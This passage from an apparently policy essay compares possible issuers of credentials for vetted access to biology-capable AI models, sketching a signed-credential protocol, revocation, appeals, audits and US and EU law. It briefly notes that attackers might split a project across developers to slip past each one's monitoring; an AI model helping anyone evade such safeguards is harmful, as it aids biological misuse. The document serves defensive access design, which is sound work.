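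For biology, the only public evidence is Anthropic's own statements. The company had enrolled its first life scientists by August. Going by what it said in September, the government helped develop the program, took some part in those enrolments, and has a say in the program's expansion.

Anthropic has not named the agency involved or explained whether officials choose participants, can veto them, or only compare names with intelligence records. Commerce lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic has mentioned no later order that requires permission for each user. The cooperation may therefore be voluntary, though Anthropic had just lost its best models for 18 days and had a strong reason to ask before enrolling users. By November the product page invited life scientists to apply, and its only mention of the government was that it had approved the return of Mythos 5 in the summer. The government's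 role in enrolment may have shrunk, or Anthropic may have left it out to keep the page short.

Whether officials only supply information or hold a veto matters to a laboratory that gets refused. If they only supply information, Anthropic makes the decision and can reconsider it. If they hold a veto, new evidence about the laboratory's safety may be useless unless it reaches an official whose name the applicant doesn't know. Anthropic and the officials could also blame each other for the refusal. A short public statement of who decides what would fix much of this without revealing any intelligence.

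Governments are more likely than companies to know when a seemingly respectable institute is a front for a weapons program. They can also prosecute applicants who lie and apply one standard to every developer in the country.

Governments are slow to approve workplaces (one US pathogen laboratory waited five years), and their decisions can follow politics unrelated to biosafety. The US health department barred its own staff from using Claude during the administration's dispute with Anthropic. Foreign scientists are in an even weaker position because they have no vote and perhaps no right to a hearing. Other governments could issue credentials to their own laboratories, but a government with a secret weapons program would vouch for its scientists too.

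### One issuer for several developers

An independent body could employ both biologists and security specialists, and it wouldn't need to sell a model or win an election. No such body exists for AI access yet. The closest plan is from NTI, which would define risk tiers for biological models and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access, according to an article Yassif wrote for the organisation in early 2026. The platform could test the idea, but it would start with specialised models instead of chatbots.

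A shared issuer would change the odds for both attackers and honest applicants. Suppose three developers offer equally capable models and vet applicants separately, and each wrongly approves 20% of attackers and refuses 10% of honest applicants. If their errors are independent, an attacker who applies to all three has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of being approved by at least one. An honest applicant who does the same has a one in 1,000 chance (0.1³) of being refused by all three.

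If a single review with the same error rates replaces the three, the attacker's chance of getting access falls to 20%, but the honest applicant's chance of total exclusion rises a hundredfold, to 10%. Real reviewers would probably make many of the same mistakes, so both differences between three reviews and one would be smaller in practice. Still, a shared issuer has to be more accurate than a single developer, and it needs a good appeals process, because the people it wrongly refuses can't apply elsewhere.

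An issuer's funding could also bias its decisions. An issuer that charged for each approval would have a reason to approve, and if developers could choose among competing issuers, they might prefer the most lenient. A flat annual fee from every developer would reduce the incentive to approve. Grants from governments or foundations would avoid both problems, but the issuer would then depend on its funders.

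### How a portable credential would work

Suppose a university group in Ghana works on Lassa fever and wants to use models from two companies. A portable credential could work as follows:

1. The issuer checks the university, the group's leader and the project. It then signs a digital file that lists the permitted subjects, the approved users and an expiry date. Each user also gets a small security device that holds a secret key.
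2. When a user logs in, the developer sends a random number and the device signs it with the key. Someone who had copied only the file could not do this. The developer also verifies the issuer's signature, much as a DNA maker does with SecureDNA's tokens, and confirms that the credential is still valid.
3. The developer relaxes its classifiers for the listed subjects and records the credential's number with each request. The issuer does not see the requests. If monitoring finds something serious, the developer sends the issuer the number and a brief description of the concern.
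4. The credential expires after a year, and the issuer repeats its checks before renewing it.
5. If a user leaves the group or misuses a model, the issuer puts that person's credential on a revocation list that every developer consults.

A revoked credential keeps working until developers next check the issuer's list of revoked credentials. If they download the list weekly, a stolen credential could work for up to seven days after the issuer cancels it. Checking at every login would remove that delay, but an outage at the issuer would then lock everyone out, which could be disastrous during an outbreak. A reasonable compromise would be to check at every login for the riskiest subjects and daily for the rest.

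The shared number would help detect attackers who split a project between companies. Each developer might see only a mildly suspicious fragment, but the issuer would receive two alerts about the same user. The number would also let the issuer track which companies a scientist uses, so the issuer should keep those records only briefly and never sell them.

A portable credential would only partly resolve the conflict of interest. The Ghanaian group could show its research plan to the issuer instead of to Anthropic, but Anthropic would still process the group's questions.

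Developers would have to agree on what the listed subjects mean, because "virology" doesn't cover the same requests in every company's classifier. They would also have to trust somebody else's judgement, and could still be sued if it proved wrong. They would probably insist on a right to refuse a credential holder. That is acceptable if they must give a reason, since otherwise the group would again have to persuade each company in turn.

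### WHO BioHub's "qualified entity" status

WHO already runs a similar scheme for physical pathogens. Its BioHub System shares samples of viruses and other agents that could cause epidemics, and a laboratory must become a "qualified entity" before it can receive any. WHO (2022) lists 15 criteria, including a biosafety manual, a biosecurity plan, staff training, incident reporting, and records of audits and inspections.

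Many of these requirements would transfer easily to AI access. The biosecurity plan, for example, has to cover staff reliability and control of sensitive information as well as physical security. Others, such as transport systems and medical monitoring of staff, make little sense for groups that work only on computers. An issuer of credentials for AI access could drop those requirements for such groups and add checks on account security.

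WHO's rules require a laboratory to document the risks of its planned experiments and choose controls to match. Only exceptional work calls for the most expensive containment. This is easier for modest laboratories to meet than a rule that demands the same facilities of everyone. Companies can qualify too, by signing an agreement that covers commercial use, so private vaccine manufacturers would not be excluded, as they are from Anthropic's free seats.

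Verification is the weak point because it relies heavily on honest declarations. Each applicant laboratory signs a standard agreement, which WHO treats as confirmation that the laboratory meets the criteria. WHO may also ask for more details and review the laboratory's performance. This may be enough for a national laboratory that WHO staff already know, but it would not be enough for an unfamiliar institute seeking help with altering viruses.

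WHO's treatment of dangerous projects is a more useful model. If planned research could be misused, the laboratory must report it to WHO before starting, and an advisory group considers whether the work is appropriate. An AI issuer could similarly give a laboratory a general credential and require a separate decision for its riskiest projects. This resembles Anthropic's division between standard and high-risk use, except that outside experts would decide.

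Developers could accept qualified-entity status as evidence of a safe workplace, which would spare those laboratories a second inspection of the same paperwork. The status could not be the whole credential, because it does not show which people should have accounts. American developers might also hesitate to rely on WHO now that the United States has left it.

### Africa CDC and other regional issuers

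A regional body could verify a wider range of applicants. Staff at Africa CDC, for example, could telephone a ministry in the right language, recognise a new university and visit a laboratory whose website is out of date. This would reduce wrongful refusals caused by unfamiliar records.

Africa CDC would need new staff to do this, including people who understand what the models can do. It would also face political pressure, because it is an agency of the African Union and answers to member governments. One of them might press it to approve a military laboratory or to refuse a scientist who had criticised the health minister. Reviewers from other countries should therefore decide such cases, with the applicant's own government allowed to supply evidence but not to vote.

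A regional credential would be of little use if developers ignored it. Before Africa CDC spends money on reviewers, at least one developer should commit to accepting its assessments for defined kinds of work, and the US government should say whether it would object. A trial could start with 20 laboratories that already diagnose dangerous viruses. Africa CDC and the developer would review them independently and compare decisions. If they disagreed about only one or two laboratories, the developer could stop repeating Africa CDC's reviews.

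Southeast Asia and Latin America would need their own arrangements. Regional issuers might then set different standards, and attackers would look for the weakest. It would help if issuers agreed on minimum criteria and occasionally reviewed each other's files.

### Sponsorship by an approved partner

Feldman and colleagues proposed sponsorship for researchers without an institution, but it could also help whole laboratories, and it is quicker to set up. A university in Boston with a Mythos authorisation could sponsor the Lassa group in Ghana if the developer and the US government allowed foreign users.

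The sponsored group would then depend on its sponsor. The university would see the group's plans and could ask for samples, co-authorship or a share of any patent in return. It could also end the arrangement after a quarrel, or lose its own access through no fault of the Ghanaians. Countries that resented supplying virus samples and then having to buy the resulting vaccines would see this as a similar arrangement.

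Contracts can make sponsorship fairer. Sponsors could agree not to claim rights in the research merely for providing access, and the developer could let a group that loses its sponsor keep working for a few months while it looks for another. Most importantly, a year of supervised use without problems should count towards the group's own credential, because sponsorship could otherwise become permanent.

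Liability may keep institutions from becoming sponsors. Few university legal offices would agree to an unlimited indemnity like OpenAI's, which could leave the university owing enormous sums for the conduct of people it doesn't employ. A developer that wants sponsors should cap their liability, or limit it to cases in which they neglected to supervise the people they sponsored.

### How the issuers compare

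The table is a judgement from the evidence so far, and the entries for independent and regional bodies are predictions.

| Issuer | Expertise | Speed | Consistency | Reach into LMICs | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer | Strong on its model, weak on unfamiliar laboratories | Fast if it employs enough reviewers | Low, because each company sets its own rules | Poor for Mythos, better for OpenAI's worldwide programs | Sales, and rivalry with applicants |
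| A national government | Strong on hostile states, uneven on AI | Often slow | High within one country | Poor for foreign laboratories | Foreign policy and domestic disputes |
| An independent body | Potentially strong on both biology and security | Depends on its budget | High across participating developers | Good only if funders pay for it | Whoever funds it |
| A regional or international institution | Strong on local laboratories, weak on AI models | Slow to set up, then possibly fast | Good within a region | Best | Member governments |

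No single issuer does everything well, so it makes sense to divide the work. Regional bodies are best placed to check laboratories, and an independent body could set common criteria and run the credential system. Developers should keep control of monitoring and their classifiers, since only they can act within minutes. A government could object to a named applicant by a deadline, but scientists shouldn't need its approval to get access.

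This would take a year or more to build. Until then, developers will remain the main issuers, and better rules for them would help sooner.

### What US and EU law requires

US law does not specify how developers must run a trusted-access program. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes safeguards on leading models as mostly voluntary, with no comprehensive federal regime for outside audits, incident reports or review before release. The physician Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic acted voluntarily on the five suspicious research cases it disclosed in September.

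California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. But it lets developers decide whom to vet and how. Sanctions and export controls are stricter and can bar a developer from approving someone, but nothing obliges a developer to approve a qualified scientist or explain a refusal.

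The EU's AI Act goes further on safety. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The EU's code of practice for these models, a voluntary way to show compliance, lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. A developer can use vetting to help meet its duties, but the Act doesn't require vetting or set rules for deciding fairly who gets access.

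Anthropic says EU law requires it to offer its detector for Claude-written text to eligible organisations such as regulators, the media and independent researchers. Lawmakers could in principle create a similar duty for biological capabilities, though a detector is far less dangerous to share.

EU data-protection law also lets individuals ask for the personal data a company holds about them and demand human review of some important decisions made entirely by software. A scientist who fails an automated identity check might use these rights. They are less helpful when a program refuses a whole organisation, and the biology programs normally assess organisations rather than individuals.

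### Minimum rules for any issuer

Because the law requires so little of issuers, applicants depend on what issuers promise, and some promise almost nothing. Anthropic's rules for its research credits, for example, make its decisions "final and binding". That is tolerable for a free grant, since rejected applicants are no worse off than before, but it would be a bad rule for access to a whole field of research.

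An issuer should publish its criteria in enough detail for a laboratory to tell whether it qualifies without hiring a lawyer, though the issuer can keep its fraud detection methods secret. It should also set a deadline for decisions, such as 30 days for ordinary cases, with a shorter one for outbreaks. If the issuer misses a deadline, the case should go to a separate reviewer. Approving late cases automatically could let an attacker get a credential by flooding the issuer with applications.

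A refused applicant needs a reason specific enough to act on. A laboratory told "we could not confirm your biosafety officer's appointment" can send a letter confirming it, but one told only "you do not meet our criteria" has to guess what to fix. Giving a specific reason is harder when the refusal rests on secret intelligence. British courts sometimes appoint special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see secret evidence and argue on behalf of someone who may not see it. An issuer could keep a few such advocates available for appeals, though it would rarely need them because most refusals will concern paperwork.

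People who took no part in the original decision should hear appeals. The issuer should publish, by country, its approvals, refusals, waiting times and the number of refusals overturned on appeal. If 60% of appeals from one region succeed and 10% from another do, the original reviewers are probably misjudging the first region's records.

These figures don't measure how many attackers got through, so auditors could also test issuers with fake applications, some from invented front companies and others modelled on honest scientists at little-known universities. The Belfer Center proposes government-licensed private auditors to enforce safeguards on AI models, and they could run these tests too. They would need to submit many applications, because an issuer that misses 5% of attackers would still reject all 60 fake attackers in a test about one time in 20.
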